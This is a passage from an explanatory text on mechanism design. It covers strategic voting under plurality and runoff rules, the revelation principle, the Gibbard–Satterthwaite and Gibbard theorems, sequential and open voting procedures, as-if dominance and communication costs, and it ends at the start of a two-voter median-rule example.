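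If all three vote honestly, each candidate gets one vote and a wins the tie, which is the worst result for voter 3. If she votes b instead, b wins by two votes to one, which she prefers. Plurality rule is therefore not strategy-proof, and truthful reporting is not weakly dominant in its one-shot game. Voting b is not dominant for her either, as the table of winners shows.

| The other two vote | Winner if voter 3 votes a | If she votes b | If she votes c |
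|---|---|---|---|
| a and a | a | a | a |
| a and b | a | b | a |
| a and c | a | a | c |
| b and b | b | b | b |
| b and c | a | b | c |
| c and c | c | c | c |

When the others vote a and b, she does best by voting b. When they vote a and c, a vote for b elects a, so she should vote c. She therefore has no dominant vote and must guess what the others will do.

Only voters who rank a last have this problem. For the other four rankings, the table shows that an honest vote is weakly dominant. For example, if a voter who ranks b-a-c votes for b and a wins the resulting tie, she could change the result only by electing c, her last choice. In 36 of the 216 preference profiles, some voter has a reason to lie. In these profiles, the voters have three different favourites and at least one of the supporters of b and c ranks a last.

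### The revelation principle

No extensive game can elect the plurality winner at every profile and also give every voter a dominant strategy for every ranking. This holds even if the organiser runs several rounds, publishes interim counts, lets voters revise their choices, or asks each voter different questions depending on earlier answers. The result follows from the revelation principle. The proof covers all extensive games at once by supposing that the organiser plays every voter's dominant strategy for them.

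Take any extensive game form, however many rounds it has, and suppose that each person i has a weakly dominant strategy for every preference Rᵢ in her domain Dᵢ. Call that strategy σᵢ(Rᵢ), picking one if there are several. Let g(s) again be the outcome of the strategies s, and define f as the outcome that results when everyone plays her dominant strategy:

f(R₁, …, Rₙ) = g(σ₁(R₁), …, σₙ(Rₙ)).

Then f is strategy-proof. To see this, take a person i with true preference Rᵢ, another preference Qᵢ in Dᵢ, and any list R₋ᵢ of the others' preferences. Person i could follow the plan σᵢ(Qᵢ) from start to finish, answering in every round as someone with preference Qᵢ would. Nothing prevents this, because the organiser cannot see her preference and the game form offers the same strategies to all her types. Since σᵢ(Rᵢ) is dominant for her, imitation does not pay:

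g(σᵢ(Rᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(R₋ᵢ)) Rᵢ g(σᵢ(Qᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(R₋ᵢ)).

The left side is f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) and the right side is f(Qᵢ, R₋ᵢ) by the definition of f, so this is the inequality that defines strategy-proofness.

If some game with dominant strategies always elected the plurality winner, f would be plurality rule, so plurality rule would be strategy-proof. It is not, because voter 3 can gain by misreporting their ranking.

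The proof compares σᵢ(Rᵢ) with an imitation only when the other players follow their own σ strategies. The conclusion therefore still holds if the strategies σ are merely an ex post equilibrium of the game, so weakening dominance to this requirement does not let an organiser implement any additional functions.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove the revelation principle however one dominant strategy is selected for each type. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* dates the principle's development to 1973–1979 and matches it with the "fair play principle", which V. N. Burkov formulated in Moscow in 1969 for planners who depend on information from their subordinates. Indirect procedures can still be useful because, as the lecture notes *Mechanism Design* point out, they can reduce how much people have to communicate or how much the organiser has to compute. Under plurality voting,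 for example, a voter names one candidate instead of submitting a full ranking.

### A runoff in two rounds

In a runoff, each voter names a candidate, the two candidates with the most votes advance, and the voters then choose between them by majority. Suppose that alphabetical order again breaks ties and that the organiser announces only the names of the finalists.

If voters 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings a-b-c, b-a-c and c-b-a and vote honestly, a and b reach the second round, where voters 2 and 3 elect b. Voter 3 no longer needs to abandon c in the first round, because she can support b in the second. With these rankings, no voter can gain by voting differently.

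If voter 1's ranking is instead a-c-b, honest voting still produces a final between a and b, which b wins, but b is now his last choice. If he names c in the first round, c gets two votes and b gets one. In the final, voters 1 and 3 then elect c, which he prefers to b. An honest voter with the ranking c-a-b would vote the same way in both rounds, so the function that selects the winner of an honest runoff is not strategy-proof.

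Naming c is not dominant for him either. If voter 3's ranking were c-a-b and the other two voted honestly, naming a would lead to a final between a and b, which a would win. Naming b or c would eliminate a. His best first vote depends on how voter 3 ranks the two candidates she likes less.

In the runoff, a voter has three possible votes in the first round and could then face seven combinations of her own first vote and the pair of finalists. She therefore has 3 × 2⁷ = 384 strategies, compared with six possible reports in the direct mechanism. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search through them, because if each ranking had a dominant strategy, the strategies for the six rankings would define a strategy-proof function.

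### Two impossibility theorems

The remaining question is whether some other function of the voters' rankings is strategy-proof. With at least three candidates and free rankings, the answer is almost entirely negative. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* concerns social choice functions that meet all of the following conditions:

- There are finitely many voters and candidates, and at least three candidates.
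- Each voter may have any strict ranking of the candidates, whatever rankings the others have.
- The function selects exactly one candidate at each profile, without using chance.
- Each candidate wins at some profile.
- The function is strategy-proof.

Every such function has a *dictator*, a voter whose favourite candidate wins at every profile. Conversely, a dictatorship is strategy-proof, because the dictator gets her favourite by reporting honestly and nobody else's report affects the outcome. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently, in 1973 and 1975 (Endriss 2013, *Strategic Manipulation*).

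Some statements of the theorem, including the one in the lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026), replace the condition that every candidate can win with *unanimity*, which requires a candidate to win if everyone ranks that candidate first. Unanimity implies that every candidate can win, and the reverse is true for strategy-proof functions.

Gibbard's own theorem is about game forms, so it also covers procedures in which voters do not submit rankings. Suppose that finitely many players each have finitely many strategies, and that these strategies determine the outcome without chance. Suppose also that at least three outcomes can occur and that every player has a dominant strategy for every possible ranking of them, ties included. Gibbard proved that some player is then a dictator, meaning, as Vlek explains, that for every outcome this player has a strategy that produces it whatever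 the others do.

Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Suppose there are three voters and ties are broken alphabetically. A voter who ranks a-b-c might honestly approve a alone or both a and b. If the other two ballots are {b, c} and {a, b, c}, only approving a alone elects a. If they are {c} and {b, c}, approving a alone elects c, her worst candidate, while approving both a and b elects b. No ballot is best in both cases, so she has no weakly dominant ballot, even though both options are honest.

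### The argument for two voters

Let f be a strategy-proof function for two voters, and suppose that each of at least three candidates wins at some profile. For each ranking R₁ that voter 1 might report, let O(R₁) be the set of candidates that voter 2 can still elect by choosing her own report:

O(R₁) = {f(R₁, R₂) : R₂ is any ranking}.

This is voter 2's *option set*. Sen (2001) credits the use of such sets to Barberà (1983) and Barberà and Peleg (1990). Because f is strategy-proof, voter 2 always gets the candidate she likes best in O(R₁). Otherwise she could gain by reporting a ranking that elects that candidate.

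Plurality rule with two voters violates this requirement. If voter 1 names b, voter 2 can elect a by naming a, since a beats b in a tie. If she names b or c, b wins, since b beats c in a tie. Her option set is therefore {a, b}. If she ranks c first, a second and b last, and honestly names c, b wins, although she could have elected a.

The option set O(R₁) always contains voter 1's favourite, say a. By assumption, a wins at some profile (Q₁, Q₂), so if voter 2 reports Q₂, voter 1 can get a by reporting Q₁. Strategy-proofness then requires that he also get a when he reports his true ranking R₁. Therefore f(R₁, Q₂) = a, and O(R₁) contains a.

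The rest of voter 1's ranking does not affect the option set. Suppose that R₁ and Q₁ both rank a first, but some other candidate b is in O(R₁) and not in O(Q₁). Let voter 2 rank b first and a second. She gets b if voter 1 reports R₁, and a if he reports Q₁. If R₁ is voter 1's true ranking, he gains by reporting Q₁, which contradicts strategy-proofness. We can therefore write O(a) for the option set whenever voter 1 ranks a first.

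O(a) contains either a alone or every candidate. Suppose it contains another candidate b but omits c. Let voter 1 rank a first, c second and b third, and let voter 2 rank c first and b second. Since c is not available, voter 2 elects b. But if voter 1 reports a ranking with c first, the option set contains c and voter 2 elects c. Voter 1 prefers c to b, so he gains by lying, again a contradiction.

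Finally, the option set must be of the same kind for every favourite. Suppose that O(a) contains only a, while O(b) contains every candidate. Let voter 1 rank b first and a second, and let voter 2 rank a third candidate, c, first. If voter 1 is honest, c wins. If he reports a as his favourite, a wins, which he prefers, so truthful reporting is not weakly dominant for him. Therefore, either the option set always contains only voter 1's favourite, and he is a dictator, or it always contains every candidate, and voter 2 is a dictator.

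The last step needs a third candidate. The landlord's rule for the bench has the mixed pattern that this step excludes. If Ana reports that she prefers the lawn, Ben can only get the lawn, and if she reports that she prefers the bench, he can get either. But with only two outcomes, no candidate c could make honesty worse for Ana than lying. If she wants the bench and says so, the worst result is that Ben chooses the lawn, which she would also get by lying.

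### More voters and other games

*Mechanism Design* extends the theorem to any number of voters by induction. Suppose it holds for n voters and f is a function for n + 1. Let voters 2 to n + 1 form a bloc that always reports the same ranking. This turns f into a function of two rankings, voter 1's and the bloc's. If the bloc could gain by switching from its true ranking to another, let its members switch one at a time. At some step the outcome improves according to the true ranking, and the member who switches at that step could manipulate f alone. The two-ranking function is therefore strategy-proof, and either voter 1 or the bloc dictates it.

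If voter 1 dictates, his favourite wins even when every member of the bloc ranks that candidate last. Changing the members' rankings can only move the candidate up relative to its rivals, and under a strategy-proof function such a change never makes a winner lose. Voter 1 is therefore a dictator for f itself.

If the bloc dictates, fix voter 1's report. The remaining n voters now have a strategy-proof function under which every candidate can win, so by the induction hypothesis one of them, say voter 2, is its dictator. Next, fix the reports of voters 3 to n + 1 at any rankings and let voter 1's report vary. By the two-voter theorem, either voter 1 or voter 2 dictates. It cannot be voter 1, because voter 2 gets her favourite when voter 1 makes the report fixed earlier. Voter 2 is therefore the dictator whatever the others report.

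The revelation principle extends this result from functions to games. Take any game form without chance in which at least three outcomes can occur and everyone has a dominant strategy for every strict ranking. Let f be the function that maps each profile of rankings to the outcome of the corresponding dominant strategies. Then f selects every outcome x that can occur in the game at some profile. To show this, start from strategies that lead to x, give everyone a ranking with x first, and replace the strategies one person at a time with dominant ones. Each switch leaves the outcome at x, since otherwise the person switching would have done better with her old strategy. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, f therefore has a dictator, k.

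Suppose that k plays the dominant strategy for a ranking with x first, but the others' strategies lead to some other outcome y. If we give each of the others a ranking with y first and replace their strategies with dominant ones, again one at a time, the outcome remains y by the same reasoning. Then f selects y at a profile where k ranks x first, which is impossible. So k can force every outcome x in the game itself, which is Gibbard's conclusion, and this holds for any schedule of rounds or announcements.

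### Ways out

Each way to avoid the impossibility result gives up one of its conditions. Majority rule is strategy-proof when only two outcomes are possible, so an organiser with three candidates can exclude one in advance, but she must do so without consulting the voters. The runoff excludes a candidate based on the voters' own first-round votes, which is why voter 1 can manipulate it.

Another way is to restrict the preferences. If nobody ranks a last, every voter has a dominant vote in the plurality table, so plurality with alphabetical ties is strategy-proof on the remaining 64 profiles. Such preferences can be expected when the candidates stand on a line with a in the middle and voters prefer closer candidates. The middle one of the voters' favourites then wins.

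Restricting the rankings people can have does not always avoid dictatorship. Dasgupta and colleagues consider an economy in which people divide fixed stocks of at least two goods. Everyone cares only about her own bundle, always wants more of each good, and prefers mixtures to extremes. These assumptions exclude most rankings of the possible allocations. Yet if a strategy-proof function always chooses an allocation in which no one can be made better off without harming someone else, it is still dictatorial, so one person receives everything.

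Money can also help, because it enlarges the set of outcomes and restricts how people rank them. Each outcome is now a winner and a list of payments, and nobody prefers paying more for the same winner. Suppose the three voters value the candidates as follows, consistent with their original rankings.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
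| Total | 7 | 8 | 4 |

The organiser asks for these values and elects the candidate with the highest total, here b. Each voter then pays the loss her presence causes the others. Without voter 3, a would win and the others would get 7 instead of 6, so she pays 1 and is left with 2 − 1 = 1. If she exaggerates her value for c enough to elect c, the others get 0 instead of 7, so she pays 7 for a candidate worth 4 to her. If she understates her value for b so that a wins, she pays nothing and gets nothing. Truthful reporting is her best choice here, and the same payment rule makes it weakly dominant for every voter. The drawbacks are that voters 2 and 3 each pay 1 to the organiser and that the method works only if people value money in the same way whoever wins.

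Allowing lotteries, which the theorem excludes, slightly widens the choice of strategy-proof rules. If the organiser draws one voter at random and elects her favourite, truthful reporting is dominant, and each candidate in the original example wins with probability one third. But every strategy-proof lottery rule based on rankings is a mixture of rules in which either only one voter affects the result or only two candidates can win.

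Weaker solution concepts let an organiser implement far more functions if people know one another's preferences. Under that condition, Moore and Repullo (1988) showed in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that a game in stages that uses money can implement almost any social choice function, provided everyone plays optimally at every point in the tree and expects the others to do so.

Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, propose a requirement between dominance and these concepts. A mechanism is strategically simple if each person can choose well from her beliefs about the others' preferences and the assumption that they are rational, without considering what they believe about her. In one such mechanism, voter 1 chooses two candidates and the others vote between them. Voters 2 and 3 have dominant strategies, so voter 1 needs only beliefs about their rankings. With the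 original rankings and ties broken alphabetically, voter 1 should offer a and c. Voter 2 then votes for a, voter 3 votes for c, and a wins the tie. If voter 1 offers a and b, both of the others vote for b.

For two voters and three candidates, Börgers and Li also find a strategically simple mechanism that treats both voters alike, which no mechanism with dominant strategies does.

### Where the revelation principle changes or fails

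A dominant strategy depends only on a person's preference, so the organiser can play it for her once she reports that preference. Under weaker solution concepts, her strategy may also depend on her beliefs, which the organiser may not know.

*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example with two people and two outcomes. Person 2 has one of two types, and the organiser and person 1 both want the outcome to match it. Person 2 prefers outcome 0 whatever his type, so his reports cannot help. Person 1 has no private preference to report but, unlike the organiser, knows which type is more likely. An organiser who lets person 1 choose the outcome benefits from that knowledge. In a direct mechanism, person 1 has only one possible report, so the organiser cannot use what person 1 knows.

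Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, reviews how much an organiser can lose under such a restriction when she wants a guarantee that holds for every distribution of preferences. He calls the lost fraction the *revelation gap*. The gap is total in trade between one buyer and one seller, where no mechanism based on truthful reports guarantees any fixed fraction of the gains from trade that the best mechanism for the actual distribution would achieve. If a coin toss instead decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it price offer, the procedure always achieves at least half of those gains. The proposer can adapt the price to what he knows about the other side, whereas the organiser has to fix her rule without that knowledge.

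A different problem is that the direct mechanism reproduces the equilibrium the organiser had in mind but may also have equilibria that the original game did not. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this can happen even with dominant strategies, because the direct mechanism may leave out a strategy that, like trader 1's extra message, made someone else's lie inferior.

Whitmeyer proves that, for equilibria based on shared beliefs, the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the organiser judges each mechanism by the equilibrium that is best for her. An organiser who gives any weight to worse equilibria will sometimes do better by allowing a message that is not a type. Payments can remove this advantage if types are independent, each person's payoff depends only on her own type, and money enters payoffs additively. A direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful can then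 come as close as the organiser likes to the payoff from any mechanism.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, study games in which a mediator collects reports and sends messages, and people take actions of their own between messages. In a direct mechanism, people report only what they know and have done, and the mediator sends only recommended actions. The paper shows that direct mechanisms can be too restrictive under *sequential equilibrium*, which requires people to act optimally at every information set, given beliefs that small mistakes by the others could explain.

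In an example by Sugaya and Wolitzky, the mediator wants player 1 to follow a recommendation and relies on player 2 to punish her if she does not. Player 2 loses by punishing unless player 1 has taken a foolish action, C, and observed a particular signal, so he punishes only if he is certain of both. In a direct mechanism, the threat fails because he cannot be certain: a player 1 who took C by mistake would lie to the mediator to avoid punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky add a "free pass" message, in which the mediator promises to disregard what player 1 reports. A player 1 with a free pass has no reason to lie, so player 2 can attribute an instruction to punish to an honest report of C followed by a mistake by the mediator. The mediator almost never sends the pass, but its existence makes the threat credible.

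This failure of the revelation principle does not affect elections in which voters only report their preferences. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the principle holds under sequential equilibrium in games with only private information, games with only hidden actions, and games with a single player.

In *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, Xiong (2024) asks which solution concepts let an organiser implement more functions when people move in turn than when they report simultaneously. Weak dominance does not, and neither does a much weaker concept under which people judge each report by its worst possible outcome. Truthful voting under plurality rule with three voters satisfies the weaker concept, because the other two may both vote for a voter's last choice, which makes her worst outcome the same however she votes. Under obvious dominance, some functions can be implemented only in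 games where people move in turn. Xiong therefore replaces the single direct mechanism with a condition on how finely people must reveal their types at each stage.

Xiong's result for weak dominance concerns which functions at least one game can implement, so other games for the same function may not work. The function must be strategy-proof whatever game the organiser uses, but the one-shot game is the only one in which strategy-proofness guarantees that honesty is dominant.

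## An open roll call between two candidates

The three voters of the secret ballot again choose between A and B by majority, but now they call out their votes in the order 1, 2, 3, and everyone hears each vote. The game tree has the same 15 histories and the same winner at the end of every path. Only the information sets change. Voter 2 now knows how voter 1 voted, and voter 3 knows how both of them voted.

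| Voter | Strategies in the secret ballot | Information sets in the roll call | Strategies in the roll call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Each voter still votes only once, but voter 3's strategy is now a plan such as "vote the same way as voter 2" or "vote A unless both other voters have voted A". Voter 1 therefore faces 4 × 16 = 64 combinations of plans instead of four pairs of votes.

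### Voter 1 loses her dominant vote

Suppose voter 1 prefers A. Each combination of plans determines who wins if she calls A and who wins if she calls B.

| Winner if voter 1 calls A | Winner if voter 1 calls B | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 36 |
| A | A | 12 |
| B | B | 12 |
| B | A | 4 |

In the first three rows, voter 1 does at least as well by voting honestly as by lying. In the last row, voters 2 and 3 both vote against whatever she says, so she gets A only by voting B. For this to happen, voter 2 must plan to vote the opposite of voter 1, which is one of four possible plans. Voter 3 must vote B after hearing A and then B, and must vote A after hearing B and then A. Voter 3's choices after two matching votes make no difference, so 2 × 2 = 4 of voter 3's plans qualify, giving 1 × 4 = 4 combinations in all.

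Honest voting is therefore no longer weakly dominant for voter 1, although majority rule is still strategy-proof. The proof for the secret ballot assumed that the others' votes did not depend on hers. Here they both vote B if she is honest and A if she lies. Calling B is not weakly dominant either, because in 36 combinations of the others' strategies, B wins if she calls B and A wins if she calls A. She therefore has no weakly dominant vote.

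Truthful voting is still weakly dominant for voters 2 and 3. When voter 3 speaks, the other two votes are fixed, and adding a vote for her favourite can never make it lose. Voter 3 may react to voter 2's vote, but voter 2 still does at least as well by voting truthfully, whatever voter 3 plans. Suppose he prefers A. If voter 1 called A, calling A elects A. If voter 1 called B, calling B elects B, while calling A leaves A a chance. Voter 1 has no such guarantee, because neither of her possible votes decides the election.

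### Who can react to whom

The organiser can choose how much each voter hears. Again, let voter 1 prefer A.

| What the later voters hear | Combinations voter 1 faces | Combinations in which only a lie elects A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Voter 2 hears voter 1, voter 3 hears nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Voter 2 hears nothing, voter 3 hears both | 32 | 0 |
| Both hear voter 1, but voter 3 does not hear voter 2 | 16 | 1 |
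| Voter 2 hears voter 1, voter 3 hears only voter 2 | 16 | 1 |
| Each hears all earlier votes | 64 | 4 |

Truthful voting stays dominant for voter 1 if only one other voter's choice can depend on her vote, but not if both can. The fifth row shows that voter 3's choice can depend on voter 1's vote even if voter 3 doesn't hear it. If voter 2 does the opposite of voter 1 and voter 3 copies voter 2, both vote against voter 1's choice.

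The pattern arises because an honest vote gives A one vote more than a lie would. A single voter who reacts can take one vote away from A, which only cancels this gain, but two can take away two votes and reverse it. The same holds for majority rule with any larger odd number of voters, because the voters who do not react may split evenly.

Wang and Zheng give an example with four voters and five candidates, A to E. Each voter ranks the candidates either in the order A to E or in the reverse order. The rule elects A if all four voters have the first ranking, B if three do, C if two do, D if one does, and E if none do. The voters report in turn, and voter 3 hears only voter 1. Truthful reporting is dominant in this game. For example, suppose voter 1 favours A, voters 2 and 4 report that they do too, and voter 3 plans to contradict voter 1. Whether voter 1 is honest or lies, there are three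 reports for A and the rule elects B. Truth would not be dominant if voter 4 could also hear voter 1. If voter 4 contradicted her too, honesty would elect C and a lie would elect B, which she prefers.

If f is strategy-proof, truthful reporting remains weakly dominant for a person whose report nobody can react to, directly or through others. The others' plans produce the same reports whatever she reports, so the proof for the one-shot game applies to her. The last person to report is always in this position. When some people can react, the organiser has to check whether their reactions could make honesty worse than a lie. Wang and Zheng's reaction-proofness condition is the general form of this check for gradual mechanisms.

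An organiser can use this to make part of a vote public. In *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024) describe a rule for five voters under which x beats y if x has the support of voters 1 and 2, voters 1 and 3, or voters 2, 4 and 5. In their procedure, voters 1 and 2 first vote without hearing each other. If they agree, their choice wins. If only voter 1 wants x, voter 3 decides. If only voter 2 wants x, voters 4 and 5 vote, again without hearing each other, and x wins only if both want it.

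Truthful voting is weakly dominant for all five voters, even though the later voters learn how the first two voted. Once voter 2's vote is fixed, one of the two votes voter 1 can cast settles the election. Voter 2 was in the same position in the roll call, which is why truthful voting was weakly dominant for voter 2 there.

### Which rules survive a fully open vote

Changing the order of the voters, or letting it depend on earlier votes, does not make honest voting weakly dominant under majority rule if everyone hears every vote. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, consider *obviously dominant* strategies. A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever a deviation first departs from it, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the deviation's best. The first voter under majority rule has no such strategy, because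 everyone else may vote against her favourite if she votes honestly and for her favourite if she lies.

Obvious dominance is usually much more demanding than weak dominance, but Mackenzie proved in 2020 that the two coincide when everyone observes every move. Nagel and Saitto (2025) cite this result in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* and add a version for a single listener, another person who can detect that a player has switched from her dominant strategy to a deviation. With everyone else's plan held fixed, the player's worst outcome from the dominant strategy, across the listener's possible reactions, must be at least as good as her best outcome from the deviation. Majority rule passes this test when voter 1 has one listener but fails it when everyone listens.

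Honesty stays dominant in an open vote under unanimity, where A wins only if all three voters want A. This is the landlord's rule for the bench with a third person added, and honesty is dominant for the same reason. Bade and Gonczarowski show that unanimity is the only supermajority rule with this property.

They also describe all the rules for two candidates that can elect either one and have obviously dominant strategies. The organiser approaches the voters one at a time and offers each a choice between electing one named candidate immediately and passing the decision on. The last voter can elect either candidate. Which candidate the organiser offers, and whom she approaches next, may depend on the earlier answers. By Mackenzie's result, these are also the only two-candidate rules that can elect either candidate and for which a fully open procedure can make honesty weakly dominant.

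### What every sequential version keeps

If f is strategy-proof, truthful reporting by everyone is an ex post equilibrium, however much people hear of one another's reports. Consider any procedure in which people take turns reporting their preferences, each all at once or in steps, and the organiser applies f to the final reports. Let R be the true profile, and suppose everyone except person i is truthful. Their answers depend only on their own preferences, not on what they hear, so their final reports are R₋ᵢ whatever i says. Since f is strategy-proof, i can then do no better than report Rᵢ.

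If person i is also truthful, the outcome is f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ). Any other strategy amounts to some report Qᵢ and leads to f(Qᵢ, R₋ᵢ). Since f is strategy-proof, she likes the first outcome at least as much as the second. This is true for every person and every profile, so truthfulness is an ex post equilibrium.

The argument requires only that the others ignore what they hear, so it also holds if they always lie in the same way. Four of the 64 combinations in the roll call consist of plans that ignore earlier votes, and they correspond to the four pairs of votes in the secret ballot. Even after someone has lied, a later voter who expects the remaining voters to be truthful still does best by being truthful. But the truthful equilibrium need not be the only one. Schummer and Velez (2019) show in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings* that reporting in turn can also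 have equilibria in which people lie.

### Would anyone vote against whatever she says?

An organiser might reply that dominance protects voter 1 against plans that no sensible person would choose, and in the roll call this is true. In all four harmful combinations, voter 3 elects B when she hears A and then B, and elects A when she hears B and then A. She decides the outcome both times, so one of these votes must elect the candidate she likes less. Voter 1 needs to trust only that voter 3 will not do that. Honesty is then voter 1's best vote whatever voter 2 plans, and voter 1 doesn't need to know what either of the others wants.

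She has little reason to lie even if she knows nothing about how the others will vote. If she regards all 64 combinations as equally likely, calling A elects A in 48 of them, and calling B elects A in 16. Her chances are the same as in a secret ballot where the others vote by tossing coins.

But this defence assumes that voter 3 cares only about who wins. She might hold a grudge against voter 1, or someone might have paid her to oppose whatever voter 1 supports. Neither motive can do harm in a secret ballot, because voter 3 does not know how voter 1 voted. Nagel and Saitto also warn that openness can help people collude if they deal with one another repeatedly, as firms do when they bid for government contracts. Dominance protects voter 1 in all these cases, even if the organiser foresees none of them.

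The weaker standard is more demanding for voters, who must predict one another's strategies, as in any Nash equilibrium. Nagel and Saitto add that people who are indifferent between two actions must also choose the one others expect.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a dollar, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If each cares only about money, it is an ex post equilibrium for the proposer to demand the whole dollar and for the responder to accept every offer. But the responder loses nothing by rejecting an offer of zero, and experiments suggest that proposers take the threat of rejection seriously. An organiser who treated every ex post equilibrium as a reliable prediction would have to include this one.

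Organisers may still have good reason to prefer an open procedure. A voter who hears A and then B knows that her vote decides the outcome, while a voter with a paper slip has to work through cases that may not have arisen. People who hear all the votes can also check the count. Nagel and Saitto cite several experiments in which a more open procedure gave results closer to what the theory predicts, even though honesty was no longer dominant.

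### As-if dominance

Nagel and Saitto propose a standard between dominance and ex post equilibrium. They call a plan *coarse* if a person could follow it even when the organiser hides as much about earlier moves as the game tree allows. In the roll call, the coarse plans are "always A" and "always B". A strategy is *coarsely optimal* if it is a best reply to every combination of coarse plans by the others. A mechanism is *as-if dominant* if everyone has a coarsely optimal strategy for each preference and every combination of such strategies is an ex post equilibrium.

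The roll call meets this standard. When the others' votes are fixed, voter 1's only coarsely optimal vote is the honest one, because the others may split. Voter 2 must also vote honestly after either vote by voter 1. Voter 3 must vote honestly when the first two votes differ, but when they agree she may vote either way, because the winner is already decided. She therefore has four coarsely optimal plans for each preference. Every combination of coarsely optimal plans elects the majority winner, and nobody can gain by deviating.

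Indifference can break the second condition. Under the landlord's rule, the bench goes in unless somebody prefers the lawn. Suppose Ana answers first, in Ben's hearing, with "bench", "lawn" or "don't mind". Ana wants the bench, and Ben does not mind. Every plan is coarsely optimal for Ben, including saying "lawn" if Ana says "bench" and "bench" otherwise. Against that plan, Ana gets the bench only by pretending not to mind. The procedure is therefore not as-if dominant, although honesty by both is still an ex post equilibrium. The ultimatum game fails in the same way, because rejecting an offer of zero is coarsely optimal for the responder.

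The standard allows for people who do not think about how others might react. To such a person, an as-if dominant mechanism looks like one with dominant strategies, and nothing she observes contradicts this. If voter 1 calls A and then hears B twice, that is consistent with both other voters having always meant to vote B, since she never sees how they would have answered a call of B. More sophisticated participants also have no reason to deviate, even if they suspect that others are naive.

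Nagel and Saitto also offer a reason why people might think this way. Suppose it takes effort to consider how others could react. If everyone has a coarsely optimal strategy, a mechanism is as-if dominant exactly when it is an ex post equilibrium for everyone to save that effort. But as-if dominance does not help against a voter with a grudge, because it tests honesty only against plans that ignore what people hear and against others' coarsely optimal strategies.

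### The cost in communication

Requiring truthful reporting to be weakly dominant can also make a procedure impractically long. Asking people in turn can avoid the direct mechanism's need for complete preference reports, but later speakers then learn something about earlier answers.

*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) measures how many bits people must send in the worst case. In its first example, Alice and Bob divide 20 items (or any other even number) into two sets of ten. Alice values one particular set of ten at 4, the remaining ten items at 1, and any other set of ten at 0. For every way of splitting the items in half, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The rule splits the items into the two sets Alice values, gives Bob the one he values at 5, and gives Alice the other.

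If Alice names her favourite half and Bob then chooses, honesty is an ex post equilibrium but is not dominant. Bob might always take whichever half she names, in which case she should name the other one. Honesty becomes dominant again if Alice names only the line between the halves. Bob then cannot base his choice on which side she prefers, and naming any other line would get her nothing.

The repair fails when there are two separate collections of 20 items and Alice's total value is the sum of her values for each. If she names her true line in both, Bob could leave her the less valuable half each time, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. If she names a false line in the second collection, he could leave her the favourite half of the first, for a total of 4 + 0 = 4. Rubinstein and colleagues call such a plan "crazy" because it ignores Bob's own interests, but a dominant strategy must be optimal even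 against that plan.

There are 92,378 ways to split 20 items into two halves. Alice can name one split in 17 bits and Bob can answer in one more, so the ex post procedure needs 36 bits for both collections. In the direct mechanism, honesty is dominant, but Bob has to state his preferred half for every split in both collections, which takes 184,756 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that every procedure for this rule in which honesty is dominant, whatever payments it uses, needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. In the ex post procedure, communication grows only in proportion to that number.

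The gap is at most exponential. Any conversation can be turned into a single round in which everyone simultaneously writes down what they would say at every point where it might be their turn. If the conversation lasts at most c bits, there are fewer than 2ᶜ such points. Nobody can react to anyone else's report, so if honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium, it is also a dominant-strategy equilibrium. The organiser can add any payments she needs with little extra communication.

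In some settings, the gap is small. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) covers auctions of m items between two bidders who can value bundles in any way, as long as extra items never lower a bundle's value. It shows how to turn any ex post procedure for such an auction into one with dominant strategies that uses at most three times as many bits plus another 2m.

In the election between A and B, an open roll call can save at most one vote, because voter 3 need not speak if the first two agree. The organiser can save that vote and keep truthful voting weakly dominant by having voters 1 and 2 write down their votes in secret and calling on voter 3 only to break a tie.

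## Two voters and three candidates on a line

When two people vote in turn and the second sees the first's vote, the first voter can still have a dominant strategy. Wang and Zheng's running example is a small voting rule with this property. Three candidates stand on a line, with L on the left, M in the middle and R on the right, and there are two voters. A voter of type L ranks the candidates L, M, R, and a voter of type R ranks them R, M, L. A voter of type M likes M best and is indifferent between the other two. The rule elects L if both voters are of type L, R if both are of type R, and M otherwise.

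| | Voter 2 reports L | Voter 2 reports M | Voter 2 reports R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 reports L | L | M | M |
| Voter 1 reports M | M | M | M |
| Voter 1 reports R | M | M | R |

The rule is strategy-proof. Suppose voter 1 is of type L. If voter 2 reports L, voter 1 elects L by reporting truthfully and M by lying. If voter 2 reports M, then M wins whatever voter 1 reports. If voter 2 reports R, a truthful report from voter 1 elects M, and she can change that only by reporting R, which elects her last choice. The same argument with L and R swapped covers type R. A voter of type M gets M by reporting it and cannot do better. The table is symmetric between the voters, so the same holds for voter 2.

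Rules in this family are called generalized median voter schemes. The rule above takes the two reports and an imaginary third ballot that always names M, and elects the middle of the three positions.

### Voter 2 hears the first report

If voter 1 reports aloud before voter 2 answers, voter 2 has three information sets with three possible answers at each, so his strategies increase from 3 to 3³ = 27. Voter 1 still has three possible reports, but for truthful reporting to be weakly dominant, it must do at least as well as the other two against all 27 of voter 2's strategies.

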